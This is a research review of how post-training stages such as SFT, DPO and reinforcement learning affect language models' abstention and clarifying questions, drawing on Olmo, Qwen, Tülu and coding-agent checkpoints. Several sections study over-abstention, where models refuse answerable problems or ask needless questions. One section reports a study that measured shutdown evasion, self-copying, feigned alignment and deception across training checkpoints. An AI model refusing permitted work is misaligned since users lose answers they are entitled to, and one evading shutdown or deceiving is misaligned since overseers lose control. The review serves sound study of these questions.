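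Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, on example conversations and then applied DPO, saving ten checkpoints in each stage. They measured whether the model used clarifications in the same places as the human supporters, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. During SFT, κ showed no trend. During DPO, it declined as training went on. Its correlation with training steps was −0.78 for clarifications and −0.70 for follow-ups.

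The frequency of clarifications did not follow the same pattern. The table shows κ multiplied by 100, and its figure for humans comes from a separate comparison between people.

| Measure | Humans | Mistral after SFT | Mistral after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a clarification | 3.05% | 0.47% | 0.93% |
| Agreement on clarifications (κ × 100) | 48.45 | 12.39 | 9.79 |
| Messages with a follow-up | 27.87% | 20.03% | 15.99% |

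After DPO, the model asked for clarification about twice as often as after SFT, but its use of clarifications matched the humans' slightly less well. Both changes could easily be noise. Each conversation had at most 22 messages, about half of them from the supporter, so the rates correspond to no more than about five clarifications after SFT and ten after DPO. The correlation over ten checkpoints is stronger evidence of a decline in κ, but the checkpoints come from a single run and are not independent. Shaikh and colleagues also began DPO from the SFT checkpoint with the highest agreement. A checkpoint chosen for its high score probably scored high partly by chance, so later scores would tend to be lower anyway.

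The preference data gives a plausible reason for the decline. 13.77% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. The count includes every kind of question, but it suggests that DPO rewarded the model for answering without asking questions.

Shaikh and colleagues also tested Llama 7B models that other researchers had tuned on human feedback. They measured the combined use of clarifications, follow-ups and acknowledgements such as "I see". Models tuned with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, used these 7.0% less often on average, and those tuned with DPO used them 12.1% less often. Agreement with humans fell by 39.0% and 42.5% respectively. Preference data can thus have a similar effect with or without reinforcement learning. In a sequence like Tülu 3's, where DPO comes before RLVR, anyone who attributed the differences between the SFT checkpoint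 and the final model to RLVR would be including any such effect of DPO.

### Abstaining when the answer is available

A model can also abstain too much. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models logic questions whose answers were all either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Triangular" had a similar effect, because the models used the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

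Ling and colleagues argue that the models could have answered many of these questions. Without the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on, which is only modestly better than chance. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, a score of 66% means it knew about a third of the answers. Many of the abstentions may therefore have been reasonable.

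To find where in training the habit begins, Ling and colleagues compared three 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoints: Base, RL-Zero-General, and Instruct after SFT. They converted each model's internal state after every layer into next-word probabilities and measured how much the probability of "Unknown" rose when it was added as an option. The increase appeared in the later layers and was largest in the SFT checkpoint, smaller in the base model and smallest in RL-Zero-General, so they attribute the effect mainly to SFT.

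The probe included neither the DPO checkpoint nor the final Instruct model, so it can't show whether those stages increased or reduced the effect. The effect may also depend on model size. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the smaller instruction-tuned models abstained more than their base models, but the gap largely closed at 26 and 31 billion parameters. The tuned Gemma models went through all of Google's post-training, so comparing them with their base models can't separate the effect of SFT from that of later stages either.

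The comparison between Base and RL-Zero-General is perhaps the most useful part of the probe, because reinforcement learning is the only training between them. RL-Zero-General gave "Unknown" a lower probability than Base did on questions that have an answer. Tülu 3 abstained less often after RLVR on questions that have no answer. If both effects occurred in one model, reinforcement learning would have made it less inclined to abstain in general, rather than specifically worse at noticing missing information. However, the two results come from different model families and different measures, and a change in the probability of one word doesn't necessarily change how often a model abstains. Running both kinds of question on Olmo 3's DPO and final checkpoints would directly test whether reinforcement learning reduces abstention in general.

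### Choices between gambles

Asking a question can be a way of avoiding risk, so it matters whether the later stages change a model's attitude to risk. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, had 20 models choose between gambles, such as one with a 70% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. The reasoning models came close to maximising the expected payoff. The conversational models did so less reliably, and their choices depended more on the order of the options and on whether outcomes were presented as gains or losses.

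Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct differed in this way too. Ge and colleagues tested the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of both branches and found no systematic effect of DPO or RLVR. They suggest that the two branches diverged at SFT, when Think learned to imitate long reasoning traces. This matches the Qwen2.5 results, where imitation alone produced large changes in abstention.

The test used only three basic pairs of gambles, presented in different ways, so it might have missed a modest effect in other kinds of decisions. The models were also given either the exact odds or a record of past outcomes, and had no one to ask for more information. A model could keep the same attitude to risk throughout training and still become less likely to ask its user for clarification.

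### A rate that rises and then falls

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested many more checkpoints. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. The researchers gave 76 tasks to 16 checkpoints of Olmo 3 Think 7B: one after SFT, one after DPO, 13 during RLVR and the final model. GPT-4o scored the responses for six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned and deception. It did not score whether the model asked questions, so the results are not direct evidence about clarification-seeking.

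The table shows how many tasks GPT-4o flagged at some of the checkpoints and how the flagged tasks differ from those at SFT.

| Checkpoint | Tasks flagged | Rate | Flagged now but not at SFT | Flagged at SFT but not now | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19 | 25.0% | – | – | – |
| DPO | 29 | 38.2% | 18 | 8 | +10 |
| RLVR, step 175 | 26 | 34.2% | 15 | 8 | +7 |
| RLVR, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 22 | 6 | +16 |
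| RLVR, step 275 | 29 | 38.2% | 17 | 7 | +10 |
| RLVR, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 3 | 13 | −10 |

The table compares GPT-4o's label for each task at SFT with its label for the final model. GPT-4o flagged six tasks both times and 54 neither time. Only the other 16 tasks show a direction of change, with 13 going from flagged to unflagged and three going the other way. If training were equally likely to change a label in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

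Pairing the results by task also shows changes that don't appear in the overall rates. At step 800 the rate was within three points of the SFT level, yet 22 of the 76 tasks had a different label. Some of these labels probably changed because of small differences in wording near the judge's threshold rather than changes in disposition. A study of clarifying questions could use the same pairing to see whether training had removed questions where they were needed or where they weren't.

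The choice of endpoints can reverse the apparent effect of reinforcement learning. The DPO stage raised the rate by 13 points and the RLVR stage then lowered it by 26, so the final model's rate was 13 points below the SFT model's. Someone who compared SFT with step 200 would have reported a 21-point rise and might have concluded that reinforcement learning makes models seek power.

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that the rate rose during DPO and early RLVR before falling. The early rise within RLVR is doubtful. Up to step 175, GPT-4o flagged between 26 and 31 tasks, compared with 29 at DPO. The rate was higher at step 200, but that was the highest of 13 intermediate checkpoints, and the rate was back at the DPO level by step 275. The later fall is far more convincing. The paired table compares each checkpoint with SFT, so it doesn't show which tasks changed between DPO and the final model.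 But even if all nine tasks flagged at the end were new since DPO, 29 tasks would have lost their flag and nine would have gained one, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.2% of the time.

The absolute rates are less reliable. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same responses, it agreed with GPT-4o on 55% of tasks at step 200 and 88% at the end. Judges agree more easily when both flag very little, so the second figure doesn't necessarily mean they had become better at recognising the behaviour.

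Another problem is the 1,024-token limit on responses. A reasoning model can easily use that many tokens before it reaches an answer, as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did on incomplete school maths problems. If the later checkpoints wrote longer traces, more of their responses would have been cut off, leaving the judge less to flag. A study of ask rates with the same limit could miss every clarifying question that comes at the end of a long trace.

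The 32-billion-parameter Think model's rate also fell, from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% at the end of RLVR. Alparslan and colleagues tested only those two checkpoints, so it isn't known whether DPO raised the larger model's rate as well.

### What still changes between stages

Even comparing the checkpoints immediately before and after RLVR doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning as a method, because the stage also adds new prompts, a new source of feedback and more training. If Tülu 3 had instead spent its last stage imitating correct solutions to the same maths problems, its abstention might have fallen just as far, since those problems presumably all had answers. The model that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned only on complete problems almost never asked for clarification. Separating the method from the data would require rerunning the open recipe with only one of them changed.

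A stage's effect also depends on the stages before it. Ettinger and colleagues write that preference tuning prepares the Think model for effective reinforcement learning. In the instrumental convergence results, DPO had raised the rate to 38%, so RLVR could lower it by more than it could have from 25%. Without DPO, the same reinforcement learning might have a smaller or different effect.

Ai2 also ran each post-training stage several times with different settings, and presumably chose the published sequence for its benchmark scores. Alparslan and colleagues' confidence intervals, such as 5% to 20% for the final 7-billion-parameter model, account for the choice of tasks but not for variation between training runs. A second run with the same data might have peaked at a different step or not peaked at all.

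The RL-Zero models allow a partial check on the influence of the training data. Ai2 trained the maths, code, instruction-following and general versions from the same base model, using reinforcement learning alone. Any difference in their ask rates would therefore have to come from the problems and how each kind is scored, or from chance variation between runs, rather than from reinforcement learning as such. The base model may ask too few questions for a decline to be visible, so the tasks would need a prompt that gets it to ask at least some of the time.

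## Training runs that change only the reinforcement learning

Researchers who train a model themselves can avoid the main weakness of the published pairs, because they choose the starting checkpoint, keep a copy of it, and know every example and reward used in training from it. They can also train twice from the same checkpoint and change only the data, a comparison that the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 checkpoints don't offer. Since May 2025, several groups have run such experiments on small open models. Reinforcement learning almost eliminated the model's refusals to answer unanswerable questions in some runs, while other runs produced a model that asked about nearly every incomplete problem.

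### The hallucination-tax experiment

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained two base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two instruct models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) on competition maths. The problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 with known answers. They used PPO for 200 steps, or about five passes through the collection. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

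In the standard run, all the training problems came from DeepScaleR. In the other runs, Shi and colleagues replaced 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of them with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini had made these by, for example, deleting a condition or making it vague. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the model has to find the erased number. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem has no single solution, but a model from the standard run assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

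The reward for a response y to a problem x was

r = 1 if k(x) × c(x, y) = 1, and r = 0 otherwise.

Here k is 1 for an answerable problem and −1 for an unanswerable one, and c is 1 for the correct answer, −1 for "I don't know" and 0 for anything else. The model therefore earned a reward of 1 for solving an answerable problem or saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of 600 unanswerable word problems from UMWP before training, 8% after the standard run, and 85% after the run with a tenth of the training problems replaced. The two runs had the same starting checkpoint, algorithm and settings, so the 77-point gap between them comes almost entirely from replacing those problems.

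| Starting model | UMWP refusals, standard → 10% unanswerable | GSM8K accuracy, standard → 10% | AMC 2023 accuracy, standard → 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Training on the unanswerable problems somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary maths. Scores fell by at most 5 points on GSM8K and by up to 10 on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, although that test has only 40 problems. On MATH-500, Llama lost 3 points and the other three models lost nothing. When half the data was unanswerable, average accuracy on answerable problems fell further for most models, from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B.

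### What each mix of problems rewards

The reward formula explains most of these changes. Suppose that a share u of the training problems is unanswerable and that the model can solve a share p of the others. Its average reward is (1 − u)p if it always answers, u if it always refuses, and (1 − u)p + u if it refuses only the unanswerable problems. The table gives these averages for p = 0.5.

| Unanswerable share | Always answer | Always refuse | Refuse only the unanswerable |
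|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

In the standard run, refusing never earns any reward, so a model that starts out refusing some problems can only gain by stopping. When 10% of the problems are unanswerable, always answering still earns far more than always refusing, but a model that can identify the unanswerable problems earns an extra 0.10 by refusing only those. When 50% are unanswerable, even a model that can't identify them does better by refusing everything.

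The same reasoning applies to a single problem. If the model estimates that a problem has probability s of being unanswerable, and it would solve the problem with probability q if it were answerable, then answering earns (1 − s)q on average and refusing earns s. Refusing is better when s > q/(1 + q). This threshold is one third for a problem the model would solve half the time, and just under 5% for one it would solve 5% of the time. In the 10% run, refusing very hard problems therefore earns more on average, even when nothing about them looks wrong.

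Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 85%, probably because it mistook some complete problems for incomplete ones. Refusing problems that it rarely solves can't explain the fall, since that would lower accuracy only a little. Mislabelled training data may have contributed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations and judged 87% of them correct, so training may sometimes have rewarded the model for refusing a problem that had an answer.

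A reward also has no effect on behaviour that the model never tries. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could earn the same reward for selective refusal as the larger models, yet it hardly learned to refuse when 10% of the problems were unanswerable. With 30%, its average refusal rate over three test sets rose to about 90%. A model that almost never says "I don't know" is almost never rewarded for it, and a larger share of unanswerable problems gives it more chances to be. The two instruct models often reached a high refusal rate within 50 steps, which suggests that they could already recognise many of the unanswerable problems and needed only the reward to start saying so.

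The standard run is the clearest evidence that RLVR can lower abstention, which also fell slightly at the RLVR stage of Tülu 3. But Shi and colleagues counted a refusal only if the final answer was exactly "I don't know", so a response that pointed out the missing condition in other words would not have counted. The standard run offered the model "I don't know" some 200,000 times and never rewarded it, so the model may have learned to avoid the phrase without becoming any worse at noticing missing conditions.

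The question "What number does the list start with?" would also have earned nothing, because none of the mixes, including those that restored refusal, rewarded a clarifying question without the fixed phrase. The 85% model had learned to end the exchange, and its ask rate might well have been close to zero.

Its refusals on school maths were well targeted. It solved 85% of the complete GSM8K problems, so it refused at most 15% of them. It also refused 99% of the unanswerable factual questions in SelfAware, but Shi and colleagues didn't test it on the answerable ones, and a model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. That makes the result harder to interpret, though they take it as evidence that the model learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge in general.

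### Runs that reward a question

Four other experiments rewarded models for questions or for identifying what was missing.

In *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO directly to released checkpoints, including Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. They removed one quantity from each of a set of GSM8K problems, mixed these with complete problems, and told the model to ask for anything it needed. A second language model played the user. It could see the original problem and quoted the part that the first model asked about. The first model received 1 point for a correct final answer. It gained another 0.5 for asking about an incomplete problem, whatever happened next, and lost 0.5 for asking about a complete one.

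Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, used questions about financial tables. One asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on about 1,300 example conversations and then applied GRPO, with GPT-4o as a user who knew which figure was wanted. Their method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to a score for the final answer. An ambiguity bonus gives 0.3 for asking when the query is ambiguous, takes away 0.3 for failing to ask, and takes away 0.3 for asking when the query is clear. The other reward measures how much the user's reply helped:

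gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it).

A frozen copy of the model supplies the probabilities. If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1, and the reward for the question is 0.3 times that gain.

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples and then applied GRPO to Shi and colleagues' maths problems, of which about 30% were unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, the model received 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it then correctly identified what was wrong, either by asking for the missing information or by explaining why there was no answer. If it didn't say "I don't know", it could receive only a point for correct formatting, which was available in either case. The model lost 1 point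 for saying "I don't know" to an answerable problem.

Acikgoz and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 25,000 synthetic conversations about travel and restaurant bookings. The model's next message in each conversation earned up to one point for using the right format, which included a marked clarifying question, and another point if a judge model rated the question as good. The judge gave zero to any message without a question.

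The table shows the change over the reinforcement learning stage in the three experiments that report rates for both complete and incomplete tasks.

| Experiment | Checkpoint before reinforcement learning | Response counted | Incomplete tasks | Complete tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking on | Question | 0.7% → 92.5% | 0% → 5.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Question | 57.8% → 99.1% | 0.1% → 5.0% |
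| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B after SFT | Question | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 26.0% |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after SFT | "I don't know" | 51.9% → 68.1% | 17.3% → 20.4% |

The results in all four rows changed in the opposite direction to the standard hallucination-tax run. Some of the larger improvements the researchers report come from models that also had supervised training. Wang and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on incomplete problems rose from 0.15% to 73.98%, but that model also had SFT. Reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy to 62.13%. Refusals by Liang and colleagues' model rose 59 points from the original instruct model, and about 43 of those points came from SFT, before reinforcement learning.

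Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen3 with thinking on and off, a comparison that *ClarifyCodeBench* lacks. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B asked for clarification on 76.1% of the incomplete problems with thinking off and 57.8% with it on. When the problems also contained an irrelevant detail, the rates were 59.1% and 29.6%. Thinking therefore made this model much less likely to ask, even though it was prompted to ask when necessary. After reinforcement learning, the difference almost disappeared (99.6% against 99.1%, without the irrelevant detail).

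### Better questions or only more of them

Asking on nearly 100% of incomplete problems is of little use if the questions don't get the missing fact. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a rough measure of how useful the questions were is the share of problems solved after the user's reply divided by the share on which the model asked. For Qwen3-8B with thinking on, this ratio rose from 78% to 86% over training. Better arithmetic can't explain the rise, because accuracy on complete problems fell slightly over the same training. With the irrelevant detail added, the ratio rose less, from 48% to 52%.

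One of their examples illustrates such an improvement. In a math problem, Axel has 50 silver pesos. Anna has twice as many silver pesos as Axel and 40 more gold pesos than he does, and the task is to find the total. Before training, with thinking off, Qwen3-8B asked whether gold and silver pesos were worth the same. The user said no, and the model gave a wrong total of 150. After training, it asked for the missing number, how many gold pesos Axel had.

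Qwen3-8B also asked more unnecessary questions on complete problems, going from one in the whole GSM8K test set to about one in every twenty problems. It still became more selective, because the gap between its question rates on incomplete and complete problems widened from 58 to 94 percentage points. The ratio between the two rates fell steeply, but the earlier ratio depends on a single question, so the gap is the better measure here.

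The evidence for better targeting is weaker in the CIGAsk experiment, where Li and colleagues trained the 7B model with each combination of rewards. The last column below shows how much the final answer overlaps with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1, for only the queries on which the model asked.

| Rewards besides answer quality | Asks, ambiguous queries | Asks, clear queries | Answer score after asking |
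|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.657 |
| Information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.733 |
| Ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.700 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.768 |

The ambiguity bonus produced most of the increase in questions, and the information-gain reward seems to have made them more useful. Without the information-gain reward, the 3B model asked about as often, but its answers after asking were almost all wrong. The answer scores in the table cover a different set of queries in each row, so small differences between them mean little. Each row also comes from a single training run.

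Only 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same proportion, about 61% of the queries on which the final model asked for clarification were already clear. This is unsurprising, because the ambiguity bonus makes asking the better choice whenever the chance of ambiguity exceeds one third. The information-gain reward doesn't depend on whether the query was ambiguous, so the model can be rewarded for an unnecessary question if the reply makes the answer more certain. That may be why adding this reward raised the ask rate on clear queries from 16.7% to 26.0%. The model asked much less often on general knowledge questions from outside the training data, about 6% to 9% of the time.

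Liang and colleagues found that a model can learn to recognise that a problem has no answer without learning to identify why. When they skipped SFT, reinforcement learning still taught the model to say "I don't know" to 65.1% of unanswerable problems, but it correctly identified what was wrong in only 8.5%. With SFT first, the figures were 68.1% and 55.1%. The 0.3 reward for saying "I don't know" was easy to get and enough to teach the phrase, but the 0.7 reward required identifying the fault, which the untrained model almost never did. When they removed the penalty for refusing answerable problems, the model correctly identified the fault in 63.8% of unanswerable problems but refused 36.2% of answerable ones, compared with 20.4% under the full penalty.

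In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz and colleagues don't report how often the model asked a question when one was needed or when one wasn't, so the results don't show whether its questions became better targeted. They acknowledge that their reward doesn't penalize unnecessary questions. The average conversation shortened from 8.12 turns to 5.82 while task success rose, so the model evidently didn't ask users an excessive number of questions, but a model that asked one question in every conversation could produce the same averages.

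### Why the direction changes

A model may not learn to ask questions just because a user can reply during training. In the CIGAsk run that rewarded only the final answer, the user was available throughout and asking could improve the score, yet the model ended up asking about only 8.7% of ambiguous queries. That rate started at zero, so the training didn't discourage questions, but it gave the model little practice at asking them. The incentive hypothesis, which explains why useless questions should become rare, doesn't imply that a model will learn to ask useful ones often within 300 training steps.

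Liang and colleagues' model depended on unanswerable training examples as much as Shi and colleagues' did. When trained without them, it refused only 4.4% of unanswerable problems, and its accuracy on answerable ones was 10 points higher than when trained with them. Liang and colleagues don't say whether they also removed these examples from the supervised stage, so the difference may not come from reinforcement learning alone.

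They also ran a test close to the one that the Tülu 3 results showed was needed. They trained the model to imitate DeepSeek-V3's responses to the problems from the reinforcement learning stage, for the same number of iterations. Imitation raised refusals on unanswerable problems to 78.4%, higher than reinforcement learning did, but the model also refused more answerable problems (24.1% against 20.4%), and its solve rate on them was 10 percentage points lower. In *SpeakRL*, preference tuning on pairs of successful and failed conversations gave a success rate less than half a percentage point below that of reinforcement learning, a difference that chance could explain. Models learned to abstain or ask by any of these methods when the training data favored doing so.

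The experiments therefore support only the fairly narrow conclusion that the direction of reinforcement learning's effect depends on which responses earn a reward and whether training includes unanswerable tasks. Without such tasks, refusing earns no reward, so models refuse less. When they do appear and questions earn some reward, models ask more, sometimes far too often. A fall in the ask rate between two published checkpoints is then a clue about the developer's tasks and rewards, and it can't be predicted just from knowing that the developer used reinforcement learning.

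These models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and most of the reinforcement learning lasted between 100 and 300 steps. A large company's training run covers many more kinds of task, and habits learned on one could offset habits learned on another. The prompts in all five experiments also told the model that it could ask or say that it didn't know, so none of the experiments shows how often the trained models would ask without that invitation. When Liang and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, the untrained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct refused 59.2% of unanswerable problems, up from 9.4%. Much of the training's effect may therefore have been to make the models readier to use an ability they already had.

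The simulated users were also unusually cooperative. Wang and colleagues' user had the missing number and replied with only that, and GPT-4o could identify exactly which figure the CIGAsk model needed. Real users can misunderstand questions, not know the answer or resent being asked. The models in the maths experiments also had no other source for a missing fact. An agent trained with reinforcement learning on repositories can search the code before deciding whether to ask, so its reward could discourage questions, encourage searching or do both.

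## Coding agents before and after agentic reinforcement learning

The before-and-after studies of coding agents measured success, steps, searching and self-checking, but not how many questions the agents asked users. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) did count questions before and after agentic reinforcement learning, but they rewarded the model for asking. None of this work shows how ordinary agentic training, without such a reward, affects a coding agent's ask rate.

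### Which checkpoints can be compared

Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-Preview look like the best open-weight pair for this comparison. DeepSWE-Preview is a coding agent that Agentica and Together AI released in July 2025. (It is unrelated to Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark, a set of 113 programming tasks released ten months later.) *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) reports that the developers trained DeepSWE-Preview with reinforcement learning alone. If they started directly from Qwen3-32B, the difference between the two models' ask rates would be the effect of reinforcement learning on software tasks. Anyone using the pair would first need to confirm that starting point in the developers' own records, because a supervised stage in between would confound the comparison.

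Even then, the "before" model would have had some agentic training in the last stage of Qwen3-32B's own post-training. Comparing the pair would therefore measure only the effect of more such training, concentrated on software. A fair test would also run both models with thinking on.

Mehta and colleagues made a cleaner pair themselves. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight coding model from Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters. The original weights did not change, so removing the adapter restores the earlier model exactly. But Kimi K2.7 Code was already a capable agent before the experiment, able to solve 60.1% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) also started from a finished model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5.

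Some developers have released checkpoints from before and after agentic reinforcement learning, but for tasks other than coding. *Reach or Solve?* uses two such sets: Agent-STAR, which plans trips and comes in three sizes, and SkillRL, which does household tasks in a text-based simulator.

*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) matches ten base models with later releases from the same families, including GLM-4.5-Air and Kimi K2. The models in each pair are separated by all of post-training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the agentic stage. Doing so for these families, or for Qwen3-Coder, would require the checkpoint from immediately before that stage.

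| Earlier model | Later model | Training in between | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | DeepSWE-Preview | Reinforcement learning only, if Qwen3-32B is the direct parent | Software |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | Mehta and colleagues' version | Reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks | Software |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Ye and colleagues' version | Reinforcement learning on 5,545 tasks | Software |
| Qwen3-32B | Trinh and colleagues' versions | Reinforcement learning with a reward for asking | Software or database queries |
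| Agent-STAR, SFT | Agent-STAR, RL | Agentic reinforcement learning | Trip planning |
| SkillRL, SFT | SkillRL, RL | Agentic reinforcement learning | Household tasks |
| GLM-4.5-Air-Base | GLM-4.5-Air | All of post-training | General |

### Why base models make a poor "before"

Yu and colleagues ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, giving each only the task and the usual tools. Five solved nothing, while the finished versions of those five solve between 38.8% and 80.6% of the tasks. Most base models can't reliably write a well-formed tool call, so a run fails before the model's programming ability is tested. The exception, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B-Base, solved 20.2%. Yu and colleagues think this has more to do with familiarity with agent-style text than with coding skill.

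The same problem would distort an ask rate. If the agent has to ask through a tool, a base model that can't operate tools will have an ask rate near zero, and post-training will appear to have made the model ask more. If the harness instead counts questions in ordinary text, a base model may produce many just by continuing the prompt, and post-training will appear to have suppressed them. Neither result would show anything about how the model decides whether to ask.

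A base model does much better if it can start partway through a task. Yu and colleagues took successful runs by strong agents, found the step at which the code first passed the tests, and gave base models the history up to that step. Nemotron Super's base model, which had solved nothing on SWE-bench Verified, produced a passing continuation for 34.6% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks when given 32 attempts at each. Researchers could use such histories to test whether a base model asks a question at the right moment, but the histories would come from agents that solved the task without asking any questions, and a model that continues text in the same style would probably not ask either.

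The gap between a base model and a finished agent is also a poor measure of reinforcement learning's effect, because SFT can close most of it. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models with a single SFT recipe, the Qwen model scored 61.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 69.2% for Alibaba's own release. Nemotron Super scored 53.1%, compared with 60.5% for Nvidia's. The remaining 7 or 8 points don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since the companies trained on different examples from Yu and colleagues.

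### Steps, searches and self-checks

Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,000 requests for changes to real repositories and 700 command-line tasks. The reward for a run was

R = (checks of the requested work that passed) / (all such checks),

except that R was 0 if the agent broke any existing behaviour that the tests protected. On the DeepSWE benchmark, the median run shortened from 150 steps to 98, while the success rate in their own runs rose from 26.5% to 43.4%. (The public leaderboard gives the original model 31.0%.)

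Each step in these runs is one action by an agent that has only a command line. Nobody can answer its questions, so the shorter runs aren't evidence that the model became less likely to ask them. They also don't establish a general trend, since runs became longer on two benchmarks and shorter on a third when Ye and colleagues compared early and late checkpoints from their own training.

| Study and benchmark | Length of a run | Reads and searches before the first edit |
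|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues, DeepSWE | 150 → 98 steps (median) | – |
| Mehta and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 3 | 102 → 78 steps (median) | – |
| Ye and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro | 37.3 → 50.1 turns (mean) | 23.1 → 35.5 |
| Ye and colleagues, ProgramBench | 155.1 → 122.8 turns (mean) | 55.7 → 83.6 |
| Ye and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 59.2 → 69.5 turns (mean) | 11.9 → 16.8 |

The increase in searching is the most consistent change in the table. It fits the innocent explanation for a fall in questions, that a trained agent finds more of what it needs by itself, but the evidence for that explanation is thin. Ye and colleagues compared runs by the same checkpoint on the same task and found that those with more searching succeeded only 0.7 points more often (confidence interval −1.9 to 3.7). Runs in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks succeeded 4.2 points more often (1.8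 to 6.6). The comparison of early with late checkpoints also leaves out any change at the very start of training, because the early figures don't describe the original MiMo-V2.5.

Mehta and colleagues read pairs of runs in which the original Kimi model had failed and the trained one had succeeded. One task was to write a solver for equations in two dimensions, but the reference functions were missing. The original model treated the problem as one-dimensional and tested its solver on data based on the same assumption. The trained model worked backwards from a known exact two-dimensional solution and used that as an independent test. Of the behaviours they describe, this comes closest to clarification, because the trained model stopped relying on a doubtful assumption. But it resolved the doubt with mathematics, which doesn't work for a fact that only the client knows. Mehta and colleagues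 also chose the pairs by outcome, so the cases illustrate the change but don't show how common it was.

### What the coding rewards imply about questions

Neither study's reward penalizes extra steps, so the incentive against asking for clarification would be strong only if the harness ends the run when the agent sends a message without a command.

The form of the reward also affects how much an agent could gain by asking a question if a user were present. In a task with 20 stated requirements, the original Kimi model put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of the 137 tests. Under Mehta and colleagues' training reward, that attempt would earn 121/137, or 0.88. If the specification had not said where the functions belonged, an agent that guessed wrongly would still earn 0.88, so asking could add at most 0.12. Ye and colleagues' reward is 1 if the work passes and 0 otherwise, so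 the same wrong guess would earn 0 and asking could add a full point.

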